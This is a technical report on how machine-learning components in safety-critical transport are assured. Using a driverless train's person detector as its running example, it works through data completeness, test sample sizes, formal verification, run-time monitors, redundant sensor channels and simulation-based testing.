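A data set is complete if it covers the whole ODD, and representative if it does so in the right proportions. To test completeness, developers can divide the ODD into cells, one for each combination of conditions, and use a program to count the images in each. For example, six levels of light, five kinds of weather, ten distances, five shades of clothing and four postures give 6 × 5 × 10 × 5 × 4 = 6,000 cells. An empty cell means data is missing, unless that combination cannot occur.

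Adding one more property with ten values would raise the number of cells to 60,000, so the grid soon has more cells than any realistic data collection could fill. The grid also covers only the properties that someone thought to name. EASA acknowledges that nobody can codify every possible background in an image.

For a single property, standard statistical tests can check representativeness. Suppose 30% of the train's running hours are dark, but only 2,500 of 10,000 images are. The expected numbers are 3,000 dark and 7,000 light. A chi-square test squares each difference, divides it by the expected number and adds the results:

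500² ÷ 3,000 + 500² ÷ 7,000 ≈ 119

At the usual 5% level, a test statistic above 3.84 is too large to attribute to chance. The developers could add dark images until the data pass the test, but the test would not reveal whether every new image came from one well-lit station.

Other methods work on whole images. Principal component analysis reduces each image to two or three numbers, so developers can plot the collection and look for gaps and clusters. Similarity measures can compare the training set with the test set. EASA also describes a "distribution discriminator", a function that should return a high probability for data inside the ODD and a low one for data outside it. It takes little effort to check because it needs no labels. Run-time monitors apply a related idea to single images in service.

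The MLEAP team reviewed more than 80 publications and tools and identified more than fifteen factors that affect how complete and representative a data set is. It tried the most promising methods on small practice data sets, then on larger ones, and finally on aviation tasks, including finding damage on aircraft and avoiding collisions between drones. Belkacem and colleagues call the results encouraging, but no tool isolated even a few of the factors, and experts had to interpret every method's results carefully. The experiments on speech recordings gave no helpful results. In practice, therefore, a claim that a data set is complete is an expert judgement supported by several imperfect measurements.

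The main difficulty would remain even with better tools. Belkacem and colleagues observe that developers could measure completeness objectively only if they knew the exact extent and distribution of what the system will encounter. For the railway, that means knowing who and what will be on the track, and how often.

The two goals also conflict, because a representative set contains few examples of anything rare. If one person in 100 on the track is lying down, a representative set of 10,000 images contains about 100 such people, too few to measure an uncommon error. Developers can collect thousands more and then weight the results by how often each case occurs:

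overall miss rate = 0.99 × miss rate for upright people + 0.01 × miss rate for people lying down

If 1% of the people a detector encounters are lying down, and it misses one in 200 of them and one in 20,000 upright people, its overall miss rate is 0.0000995, just within the target of 0.0001. But it is 100 times as likely to miss someone who has collapsed as someone upright, so developers need to report the separate rates as well as the total. The 1% share is also uncertain, because it comes from counts of rare encounters.

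### How many test examples are enough

Even a perfectly representative test set gives only an estimate of the true miss rate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far off that estimate is likely to be. If a test uses *n* independent examples, the chance that the measured rate differs from the true one by *e* or more is at most 2 exp(−2*ne*²). Setting this equal to an acceptable chance of error *d* and solving for *n* gives:

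*n* = ln(2/*d*) / (2*e*²)

To estimate the train's miss rate to within 0.0001 at 95% confidence, developers set *e* = 10⁻⁴ and *d* = 0.05. The numerator is then ln 40, or about 3.69, and the denominator is 2 × 10⁻⁸, so they need about 184 million examples. Because *e* is squared, a margin ten times smaller would require 100 times as many.

A large project might manage to collect 184 million frames, which at 25 frames per second is about 85 days of video with somebody in every frame. But frames from the same video are not independent. If each person stays in view for ten seconds and the detector finds them in either all 250 frames or none, the footage contains fewer than 740,000 independent examples. Filming the same 20 volunteers in the same depot would reduce that number further.

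Tighter bounds reduce the number enormously. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any miss rate, including 50%, where results vary most and where even a more exact calculation would need about 96 million examples. Results vary far less when misses are rare. The railway also has no need to know the rate precisely, only that it is below one in 10,000. With no misses in *n* independent examples, developers can claim this at 95% confidence once (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ falls to 0.05, which takes about 30,000 examples. Each miss raises the requirement:

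| Misses in the test | Independent examples needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 3 | 78,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |

A detector that is only slightly better than it needs to be will probably fail a test of 30,000 examples that allows no misses. If its true miss rate is one in 20,000, its chance of passing is about 22%. At one in 100,000, the chance rises to about 74%. Developers should therefore choose the size of the test and the number of misses they will allow before they begin. If they extend the test each time the detector fails, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

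Repeated testing also weakens the result. Developers who try 20 versions and keep the best may have picked the one that scored best by luck. If they fixed all 20 versions in advance, they can allow for this under Hoeffding's inequality by dividing *d* by 20, which raises the requirement from 184 million to about 334 million. Once they start adjusting the detector in response to its test results, the test set has in effect become training data, and they need a new test set.

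None of these formulas helps if the test examples differ from what the train will encounter. Developers could collect 184 million independent images in summer and still have no evidence of how the model performs in snow.

EASA also asks for a limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on its training data and its error in operation. This is harder to bound, because training selects the parameters that happen to fit those particular data. One classical bound uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension *D*, the largest number of examples that a type of model could label in every possible way. For *n* training examples, the gap is, with probability 1 − *d*, less than:

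√[(*D* ln(2*n*/*D*) + ln(1/*d*)) / *n*]

If *D* and *n* are both one million, the formula limits the gap to 83 percentage points, which is useless. Limiting it to one percentage point would take about 124 billion images. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for large neural networks unless the developers have an unreasonable amount of data. Belkacem and colleagues tried several bounds on aviation tasks and got precise results for moderately sized networks but inconclusive ones for deep networks, the kind usually used to interpret camera images. Testing on fresh data therefore gives more useful evidence about the train's detector, despite the amount of data it requires.

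### Small changes to the input

Robustness tests show whether the detector still responds correctly when developers alter the test images. For example, they might take every image in which the detector found a person, add as much blur as the train's vibration produces, and count how many people it now misses. EASA wants the size of such changes to reflect the ODD, since a detector that fails only under worse blur than the train will produce may still be good enough.

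Belkacem and colleagues distinguish several levels of change, including changes to pixels, objects and whole scenes. Sensor noise alters pixels, a raised umbrella alters an object, and a parked locomotive that hides half the track alters the scene. Developers can easily add noise to an existing image, but they usually need new footage or a simulator to include the locomotive.

A basic robustness requirement is that the detector's answer should stay the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount *e*. In symbols, for an image *x* and a detector *f*:

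if |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ *e* for every pixel *i*, then *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*)

Testing cannot rule out that a small change to an image will make an image network give a wrong answer. If each pixel in a one-million-pixel image can stay the same or get one step brighter or darker, there are 3 to the power of one million possible images, too many to test. Developers can search for the most damaging changes, and researchers have often found harmful ones too small for a person to notice. But a harmful image may still exist even if the search doesn't find one.

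The requirement is also weaker than it looks. A detector that always reports a clear track meets it perfectly.

### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification replaces sampling with a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated range. Many networks consist of units that add up weighted inputs and output either the sum or zero, whichever is larger. Consider a tiny network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1, and this output:

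*y* = max(0, *a* − *b*) + max(0, *b* − *a*)

Suppose engineers want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. One method, abstract interpretation, computes a range of possible values for each unit. In its simplest form, it finds that each of the two terms lies between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. The calculation is fast and never misses a violation, but this range is too wide to prove the claim. Another method splits the problem into cases. If *a* is at least as large as *b*, the second term is zero and *y* equals *a* − *b*, which is at most 1. The other case is the same with *a* and *b* swapped, so *y* never exceeds 1.5.

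Splitting takes much more computation in a larger network, because each unit can double the number of cases. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

The best-known early success involved ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its original version looked up advice in a table that took up more than two gigabytes, so its developers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in a fraction of the memory. Each network has 300 units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (*r*), the direction to it (*θ*), its heading relative to the drone's (*ψ*), and the speeds of the drone (*v*) and the other aircraft (*w*). The system chooses a network based on the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are at the same height. That network scores five options (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system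 advises the one with the lowest score.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University checked ten properties of these networks. One was that if the other aircraft is directly ahead and flying towards the drone, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". With distance in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, this becomes:

if 1,500 ≤ *r* ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ *θ* ≤ 0.06, *ψ* ≥ 3.10, *v* ≥ 980 and *w* ≥ 960,
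then score(clear of conflict) > the lowest of the other four scores

Their program looked for a counterexample, an input within these limits for which "clear of conflict" had the lowest score. It extended the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities, and split a unit into its two cases only when necessary. It ruled out a counterexample in all 42 networks they checked for this property, which proves the property for all of the infinitely many encounters in the range. It found violations of some other properties, and in a few cases it ran out of time.

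The proof covers a narrow situation. At those speeds the aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second apart, and the proof does not show whether the advice comes early enough. A proof of this kind also normally treats the network's arithmetic as exact, but the drone's computer rounds its results, so developers still have to show that the conclusion holds after rounding and conversion.

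Verifiers have improved a lot since 2017. Newer tools such as α,β-CROWN, which has repeatedly won the field's annual competition, calculate ranges on graphics processors and split cases only where the ranges are too loose. They settle most of the original ACAS Xu questions in seconds or minutes and can prove some properties of image networks with millions of parameters.

Those properties are mostly local, meaning they concern small changes around one particular input. Belkacem and colleagues found the same limit in 2024, except for some systems with few inputs, and described most of the available tools as academic. Numalis, one of the three organisations in the project, sells a verification tool of this kind, so their caution is unlikely to come from a bias against the technique. Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal methods among the methods still being studied as a way to satisfy aviation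 regulators.

ACAS Xu suits formal proof because, unlike a camera-based system, it has five inputs with physical meanings, and its developers already had a table of the right answers. Its ODD is also comparatively easy to write down. Werner applied the W-shaped process to a similar set of collision-avoidance networks and obtained a more detailed ODD than earlier ones for the same task.

For the train, the corresponding property would be:

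for every image *x*, if *x* shows a person on the track, then *f*(*x*) = "obstacle"

The second half is easy to express because *f* is the network, but the first half has no formula. Nobody can define a person in terms of pixels, which is why developers trained a detector. A poster of a person can produce nearly the same pixels as a real person.

Engineers can prove that the detector's answer stays the same for every small change to one particular photograph of a person. An image of another person, in a different coat and ten metres further away, falls far outside that range, and a million such proofs would still leave nearly all possible images uncovered. Engineers could extend the range by using a simulator to prove that the detector finds a simulated person at any distance between 50 and 300 metres, but the result would hold only for simulated images. The brake control is a better candidate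 for proof because its input is the detector's report and engineers can write down the rule "if the detector reports a person, apply the brake".

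## Run-time monitors, backup channels and safe stops

Engineers can't prove that the driverless train's detector will report every person on the track, and some misses will remain after testing. The train therefore needs a way to catch wrong outputs while it is running, and a safe response when it catches one.

### The Simplex architecture

The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. It pairs a capable controller that engineers cannot fully verify with a simpler one that they can. The capable controller runs the machine until the machine nears an unsafe state, and a switch then gives control to the simpler one. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, 2026) extends the idea to obstacle detection in driverless cars. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*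 (2026) also builds on Simplex, because testing and verification cannot anticipate everything a learned system will encounter.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, applies the design to uncrewed aircraft. An AI component is one example of what ASTM calls a complex function, meaning one that has not gone through the accepted aviation assurance process. Four conventionally assured parts surround it:

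- an input manager, which rejects impossible values and checks whether different sources agree;
- a safety monitor, which compares the behaviour of the complex function or the aircraft with a limit;
- a switch, which passes on exactly one command at a time;
- a recovery function, which supplies a safe alternative command.

Developers can then improve the AI component after approval with few changes to the certification, because the safety argument depends on the other four parts. ASTM warns designers not to use the arrangement to make up for a poor component.

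### One cycle on a taxiing aircraft

TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing neural network, helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a runway. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), the network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. A handwritten controller converts those estimates into a steering angle. Boeing wanted the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the line. Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* reports that Boeing has also demonstrated taxiing based on machine learning on a Cessna Caravan in a project with EASA.

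Suppose such an aircraft is moving at 5 metres per second and must stay within 6 metres of the centreline. One cycle might go like this:

1. **Input.** The camera takes an image. The input manager receives the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and checks it against the wheel speed.
2. **AI output.** The network reports that the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, so the controller keeps the steering straight. In fact the aircraft is heading 10 degrees off.
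3. **Check.** According to satellite navigation, the aircraft is 3.4 metres from the centreline, which is the monitor's trigger limit.
4. **Switch.** The switch disconnects the network's steering command.
5. **Fallback.** The recovery function brakes the aircraft to a stop.

The trigger limit must be well inside the 6 metres because the aircraft keeps drifting until it stops. If the monitor and switch take half a second to respond, it moves another 0.4 metres sideways. Braking at 1 metre per second squared then takes 12.5 metres, which adds 2.2 metres of drift. At twice the speed, the total drift would exceed 9 metres, so no trigger limit would be early enough. ASTM requires designers to work out the conditions in which both the monitor and the recovery function are effective, and to operate the system only in those conditions.

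*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes a learned taxiing system whose network misidentified a runway marking as the centreline and steered the simulated aircraft off the runway. A monitor that relied on the network's own position estimate would not have detected the error, so the monitor needs an independent source of position data.

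Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes a demonstration that Collins Aerospace built on the 2017 version of F3269, using several different monitors. Collins Aerospace put a simulated defect into the learned component of Boeing's taxiing system, and the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This shows that the mechanism can work, but a test with a planted defect can't be used to estimate how often the monitors would catch an unexpected one.

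### Physical limits and safety envelopes

The taxiing monitor enforces a safety envelope, a set of limits on quantities such as position and speed. Engineers can verify it by conventional methods because its rules are explicit. However, it can react only to what its sensors measure. A similar monitor on a train would not detect a person on the track if it measured only the train's own speed and position.

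For that, the train needs a second obstacle detector simple enough to analyse. Bansal and colleagues describe one that uses lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, and a classical algorithm that groups the measured points into objects. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if its height *y* satisfies:

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

The constants *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With illustrative values of 0.02 and 0.1 metres, the guarantee covers an adult 1.7 metres tall up to 80 metres away. A train that takes one second to react and brakes at 0.8 metres per second squared could stop within that distance from about 38 km/h. A person lying on the track, 0.3 metres high, is covered only up to 10 metres away, which would limit the train to about 12 km/h. The detector may well find that person from farther away, but the proof does not guarantee it.

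### Out-of-distribution detection

An out-of-distribution monitor checks for inputs unlike the training data. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a simple one for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They measured the brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values and number of edges in each training image. In operation, the monitor rejects any image for which one of these measurements is extreme.

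The monitor worked well on some damaged images and badly on others. With the strongest change in brightness, the network was wrong on 60.5% of images and the monitor rejected all of them. With a medium frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 38.6%, but the monitor let through about 85% of those errors. With slight random noise, the monitor caught every error but also rejected nearly every image that the network got right.

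Unusual content is harder to detect than unusual brightness, because an image with unusual content can have ordinary brightness and colour. In a stress test in *RailVQA* (2026), a detector designed to find people and cars logged "No objects" while a bicycle lay across a rail. The RailVQA system's large model, which interprets both images and text, then found the bicycle. But that model is also a trained component, so under F3269 it would need its own assurance before it could serve as the safety monitor.

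*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring over different periods to catch both sudden changes, such as a lighting failure, and gradual ones, such as plant growth. Even a perfect out-of-distribution monitor would miss errors on familiar inputs, for example when a person detector overlooks someone in an ordinary coat on an ordinary evening.

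### Uncertainty estimates

Most detectors attach a confidence score to each object they report. A low score can warn of a doubtful detection, but a person the detector misses altogether may have no score. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested whether confidence could warn of missed road users in lidar data from driving. They measured how often a frame with a miss was rated more suspicious than a frame without one. The rate using confidence was 43.6%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects and so have a higher top score.

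The paper's own monitor calculates statistics from values inside the detector over several successive frames. A small second network uses these statistics to predict whether the detector is missing something, and reaches 70.4%. This is better than relying on the detector's confidence scores, but the second network is also a trained model that would need its own assurance.

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a margin. Developers run the detector on *N* calibration examples, measure its error on each and sort the errors from smallest to largest. They choose a tolerated failure rate *ε* and take the *k*th smallest error, where:

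*k* = (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up

With 99 examples and a tolerated rate of 10%, *k* is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 12 pixels, the developers enlarge every box the detector draws by 12 pixels on each side. The next error then has at most a 10% chance of exceeding 12 pixels, if the new example is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that all 100 examples were equally likely to come in any order.

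In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023), enlarging the detector's boxes raised the share of signals that lay entirely inside them from 10.6% to about 90%. This figure covers only signals that the detector found, since a missed signal has no box to enlarge. The guarantee is also an average. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a method can reach 90% by succeeding on familiar cases while systematically failing on new ones.

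The exchangeability condition often fails in real operation. It did not hold in *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2026), because the calibration samples came from a few flights and a different controller. The margin still covered 716 of 790 samples (90.6%) on a later flight. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single flight, and samples taken moments apart are not independent.

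Conformal prediction is much less practical when the target failure rate is very low. For a rate of one in 10,000, the formula needs at least 9,999 calibration examples, and with exactly 9,999, the margin equals the largest error among them.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Dario and colleagues compared three monitors on 2,212 synthetic landing images. One checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the ODD, one was the out-of-distribution monitor described above, and one looked for unusual values inside the network. They counted the network as wrong if it missed the runway or placed its box too inaccurately. The figures are percentages of all images:

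| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors let through | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Internal values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together the monitors caught about half the errors, but they also rejected so many correct outputs that 17.7% of the accepted ones were still wrong, compared with 20.2% without any monitor. The ODD monitor did little better than rejecting images at random, although an operator may want it to reject images taken in conditions the network was not designed for, even when the network is right. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct outputs for safety-critical use.

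Yatbaz and colleagues report a similar trade-off for their best monitor. The detector missed at least one road user in about 15% of the test frames.

| Frames with a miss that the monitor flagged | Frames without a miss that it also flagged |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

In 1,000 frames, the 90% setting would correctly flag about 137 and wrongly flag about 544. A train detector that misses one person in 100 would need a monitor that catches 99% of those misses to reach the target of one in 10,000. At that setting, every version that Yatbaz and colleagues tested wrongly flagged between 92% and 95% of the frames without a miss, so a train that braked at each alarm would hardly move.

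Results can look much better when the problem is obvious. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) reports almost no false alarms for a simulated taxiing aircraft at a tolerated risk of 5%. Conditions such as darkness steadily degraded the simulated camera images, which is easier to detect than one missed pedestrian in an otherwise normal scene. For now, monitors for subtle misses are better suited to triggering a mild response, such as a lower speed, than an emergency stop.

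### Two channels and a common cause

A backup channel can compensate for the detector's misses without predicting them. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one person in 100, and the train brakes if either detects someone. If the misses are independent, the two sensors together will miss one person in 10,000, which just meets the target.

Now suppose that 10% of each channel's misses have a common cause that defeats both at once. If *p* is the miss rate of each channel and *s* is the share with a common cause, the joint miss rate is:

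*sp* + [(1 − *s*)*p*]² = 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

That is about 1.1 people in 1,000, roughly eleven times the target, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause.

| Share of misses with a common cause | People both channels miss, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 1% | 2 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 50% | 50 |

In the 10% case, adding a third channel with the same weakness would only reduce the number of people missed from 10.8 to 10.0 in 10,000. Two channels would meet the target only if each missed no more than about one person in 1,000.

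Fog is an obvious common cause of failure for a camera and a lidar. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) lists fog and heavy rain as significant influences on the safety of a driverless train. Distance is another common cause, especially for two cameras. When *SynRailObs* (2025) compared four detectors on railway obstacles, their average precision (a score that reflects both misses and false detections) fell from about 70% within 15 metres to between 42% and 48% at 60 to 75 metres. At 70 metres an obstacle was less than 20 pixels in size, and a second camera of the same kind would capture no more detail.

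Designers can easily overestimate how much protection redundancy provides. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes a hypothetical system with three cameras and three networks. The squared error of the network studied in the report is four to six times as large at night as in other conditions, even though the training data included night images. If all three channels use that network, they will all be less accurate at night.

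Engineers can test for a common cause by running both channels on the same recorded encounters. Of every 100 people the camera misses, the lidar should also miss about one if the misses are independent, and about 11 if a tenth of the camera's misses have a cause that also affects the lidar. The recordings must include fog, night and distant people, the cases that matter most.

If the train brakes when either channel reports an obstacle, it also brakes for every false alarm from either one. Three channels with a majority vote would cause fewer needless stops, but the system would fail to detect a person whenever at least two channels did. If each channel misses one person in 100, the system would miss about three in 10,000, even if the misses are independent.

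### Where it is safe to stop

Braking is usually the right fallback for a train, because the signalling system keeps other trains away from a stopped train. But braking can injure standing passengers, and stopping in a smoke-filled tunnel may put everyone on board in more danger than continuing. The railway therefore has to decide in advance where its trains should not stop.

Bansal and colleagues revised their car design to avoid unnecessary stops. In an earlier version, the conventional safety layer could override the AI only with a full stop, which made the car too cautious even when the AI was working properly. In the new version, the safety layer first sends back the constraint that the AI's plan violates, such as an obstacle in the car's path, and requests another plan. It takes over only if the new plan is also unsafe.

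An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its recovery function has to be a manoeuvre. ASTM gives the example of automatic ground collision avoidance, which the US Air Force uses on F-16 fighters. Here the unassured function is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. When impact is imminent, the system takes control, steers the aircraft away from the ground and then returns control to the pilot.

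Switching off a faulty component is not always safe. For the runway-alignment system, Paul and colleagues rate loss of steering guidance as catastrophic, the same as misleading guidance, because an aircraft that has just touched down still needs steering. The system's fallback must therefore keep working after the main function fails.

For road vehicles, regulators call the end state of a safe stop a minimal or mitigated risk condition. Stopping in a live traffic lane can cause a rear-end collision, and stopping at a fire scene can block fire engines. Pulling onto the shoulder or leaving at the next exit is often safer, but the car then has to steer and detect other traffic for longer. If the fault is in its perception, it needs a second set of sensors and a simpler planner to reach the shoulder. Stopping in the lane remains the last resort because it needs little more than working brakes.

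## Testing in simulation and on closed tracks

Engineers can use labelled images to measure how often the train's detector misses a person, but not to find out whether the train would stop in time. For that, they have to test the detector, monitors, brake control and brakes together in dangerous situations. They can't send people onto a live railway to do this, so they use simulators and closed tracks. Much of the published work is about cars, but the methods also apply to trains.

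### Turning a situation into a test

A scenario describes a short piece of traffic, including the road or track, the conditions, who else is there and how they move. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) sets out three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a sentence, such as "a person crosses in front of the train". A logical scenario gives ranges, such as a person 50 to 700 metres ahead who walks at 0.5 to 2 metres per second. A concrete scenario fixes every value, such as 300 metres and 1.2 metres per second at dusk, and is the only kind engineers can run.

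Scenarios come from crash records, driving logs and expert-written lists, and the ODD determines which of them apply. The European Commission's rules for automated valet parking include one such list. Testers place the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user the car can detect and react to, in places such as behind a curve and near the top of a downward ramp. The manufacturer specifies that object, so the test's strictness depends on the manufacturer's choice, although the approval authority can demand extra scenarios.

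A University of Michigan group combined all these sources to test driverless cars. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method, and *Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it. The group chose 14 driving skills from existing libraries to suit an urban ODD, then compared them with local crash records. The crash types the test covered made up 63.3% of crashes reported in the county in 2021, so more than a third fell outside it.

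One skill is responding to a car that cuts in. The researchers took 11,701 cut-ins from recorded driving and described each with two numbers, the gap *d* and the difference in speed Δ*v* at the moment the other car starts to move across. If the other car is slower and holds its speed, the car behind must brake at a rate of at least:

Δ*v*² ÷ 2*d*

If a car cuts in 20 metres ahead while travelling 10 metres per second slower, the car behind must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared to avoid hitting it. If the gap is 5 metres, it must brake at 10 metres per second squared, which is about the most that tyres can deliver on a dry road. These figures leave out reaction time.

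Liu and colleagues graded the cases by how much braking they required, dropped the trivial and the unavoidable ones, and sampled the hard ones most densely. This produced 36 test cases. They ran each case three times, because the software does not always respond the same way, and counted any collision as a failure.

Liu and colleagues attach a 95% confidence level to a set of passed cases, but this assumes that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. In the cut-in example, they set the probability of no hidden failure near a passed case to 1. Trained models can respond very differently to similar inputs, so the assumption needs separate evidence. If the 36 cases were a random sample, passing all of them would show only that the car crashes in fewer than about 8% of such cut-ins.

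### What coverage can and cannot show

Coverage is the share of items on a list that the tests have exercised. The items may be requirements, combinations of conditions or types of scenario. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two coverage measures by De Gelder and colleagues. One measures how much of the ODD the recorded driving covers, and the other measures how much of the recorded driving fits the catalogue of scenarios. The second can expose a gap in the catalogue, for instance if a recording shows someone pushing a trolley along the rails and no category fits.

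Neither measure can reveal a situation that is missing from both the catalogue and the recordings. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) makes the same point about coverage based on descriptive tags, which experts have to think of first. It also describes a way to model completeness as drawing balls from an urn. If a category makes up a share *p* of all encounters, the chance that *n* independent recordings contain no example of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula as for a test without a miss. About 30,000 recordings therefore reduce this chance to 5% for a category that makes up one encounter in 10,000, but only to 97% for one that makes up one in a million. If there were 1,000 different categories of that rarity, they would together account for one encounter in 1,000, ten times the train's permitted miss rate, yet 30,000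 recordings would contain only about 30 examples. The calculation also needs a value for *p*, which nobody knows for an unknown scenario.

Pooling data helps, and *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes SUNRISE, a European project that links scenario databases through a common interface. But the practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, reported no established method for deciding when coverage is sufficient.

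### The cost of random testing

Engineers could avoid choosing scenarios by letting a simulator generate encounters at random, as often as they occur in service. If the true miss rate is *p*, the standard error of the rate measured over *n* independent encounters, as a fraction of *p*, is:

√[(1 − *p*) ÷ (*np*)]

For a miss rate of one in 10,000 and a relative standard error of 10%, *n* is about one million examples. The test would produce about 100 misses, and that number determines the precision. Testing 30,000 examples without a miss would support the train's target, but it would only put an upper limit on the rate, so it couldn't show whether a new version is better than the old one.

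At one obstacle per 1,000 train-hours, a million real encounters would take a billion train-hours, or about 274 years for 1,000 trains each running ten hours a day. If a simulated encounter takes 30 seconds to compute, 1,000 computers could simulate a million in about eight hours. Simulation alone can therefore solve much of the problem of testing the train, provided the simulator is realistic. A million runs may still be too few for rarer events, or too expensive for tests with a real vehicle.

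### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of situation *x* in service and *f*(*x*) the chance that the detector misses a person in it. The overall miss rate is:

*P* = Σ *p*(*x*) *f*(*x*)

Testers choose situations with different probabilities, *q*(*x*). Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

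*P* = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*)] × *f*(*x*)

So they can draw situations from *q*, multiply each miss by the likelihood ratio *p*(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*), and average over all runs. The result is correct on average if *q*(*x*) is above zero wherever a miss is possible.

Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves a dark coat at dusk, the detector misses 10% of those people, and it never misses anyone else. The true rate is 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. Testers run 2,000 encounters and make half of them dark coats at dusk. They see about 100 misses, each with a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is:

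100 × 0.002 ÷ 2,000 = 0.0001

The relative standard error is again about 10%, with 500 times fewer runs.

Testers can rely on fewer runs only if they know which conditions produce the misses. Suppose the detector also misses one person in 10,000 in ordinary conditions, which doubles the true rate. About nine times in ten, the 1,000 ordinary runs would include none of these misses, and the testers would report half the true rate. In the remaining cases, a single ordinary miss would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate to more than five times the true rate. The method would still be correct on average, but nearly every individual test would give a misleading estimate. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) calls the choice of sampling distribution the critical part.

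### A claimed speed-up of up to 100,000

The best-known use of importance sampling for driverless cars is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when a vehicle near the car under test should make a hostile move, such as cutting in. They trained it only on critical moments, because most driving involves no danger.

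On a simulated two-lane highway, random testing needed 190 million runs of 400 metres to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. The new method needed 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. The car crashed in about three of every 1,000 hostile runs, compared with 1.6 of every ten million ordinary ones. After weighting, the two methods' estimates of the crash rate agreed within the precision of the test. One way of training the network, which Feng and colleagues rejected, produced a test that underestimated the crash rate.

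The 100,000-fold speed-up comes from tests on two closed tracks, where a real car drove among virtual vehicles. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 and 117 runs as random testing would after 25 million and 21 million. The random-testing totals must be calculated, because nobody could drive that many runs on a track. The speed-up in simulation, which ranged from about 940 to 2,400 times, is better supported. The tests varied traffic and road layout but not weather.

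The 2026 work extends the approach to whole urban trips, but it comes from largely the same group, so it is not an independent check of the speed-up. Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, and estimated one crash every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The system passed 6 of the 14 skill tests and, when a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, hit them in 79% of cases. The researchers accept that it may not match commercial systems, so the result does not show how safe Waymo's cars are. The test also found faults nobody had listed, including unexpected stops at certain roundabouts, which the developers then fixed.

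The 2026 method chooses which nearby vehicle should become hostile by estimating the chance of a crash, using a model of human driving in place of the car under test. If the car fails in a situation where a person would cope, the method does not make that situation more common, so the failure appears only at its natural rate. This could matter a great deal, because Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of driverless-car crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

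### Judging a simulator

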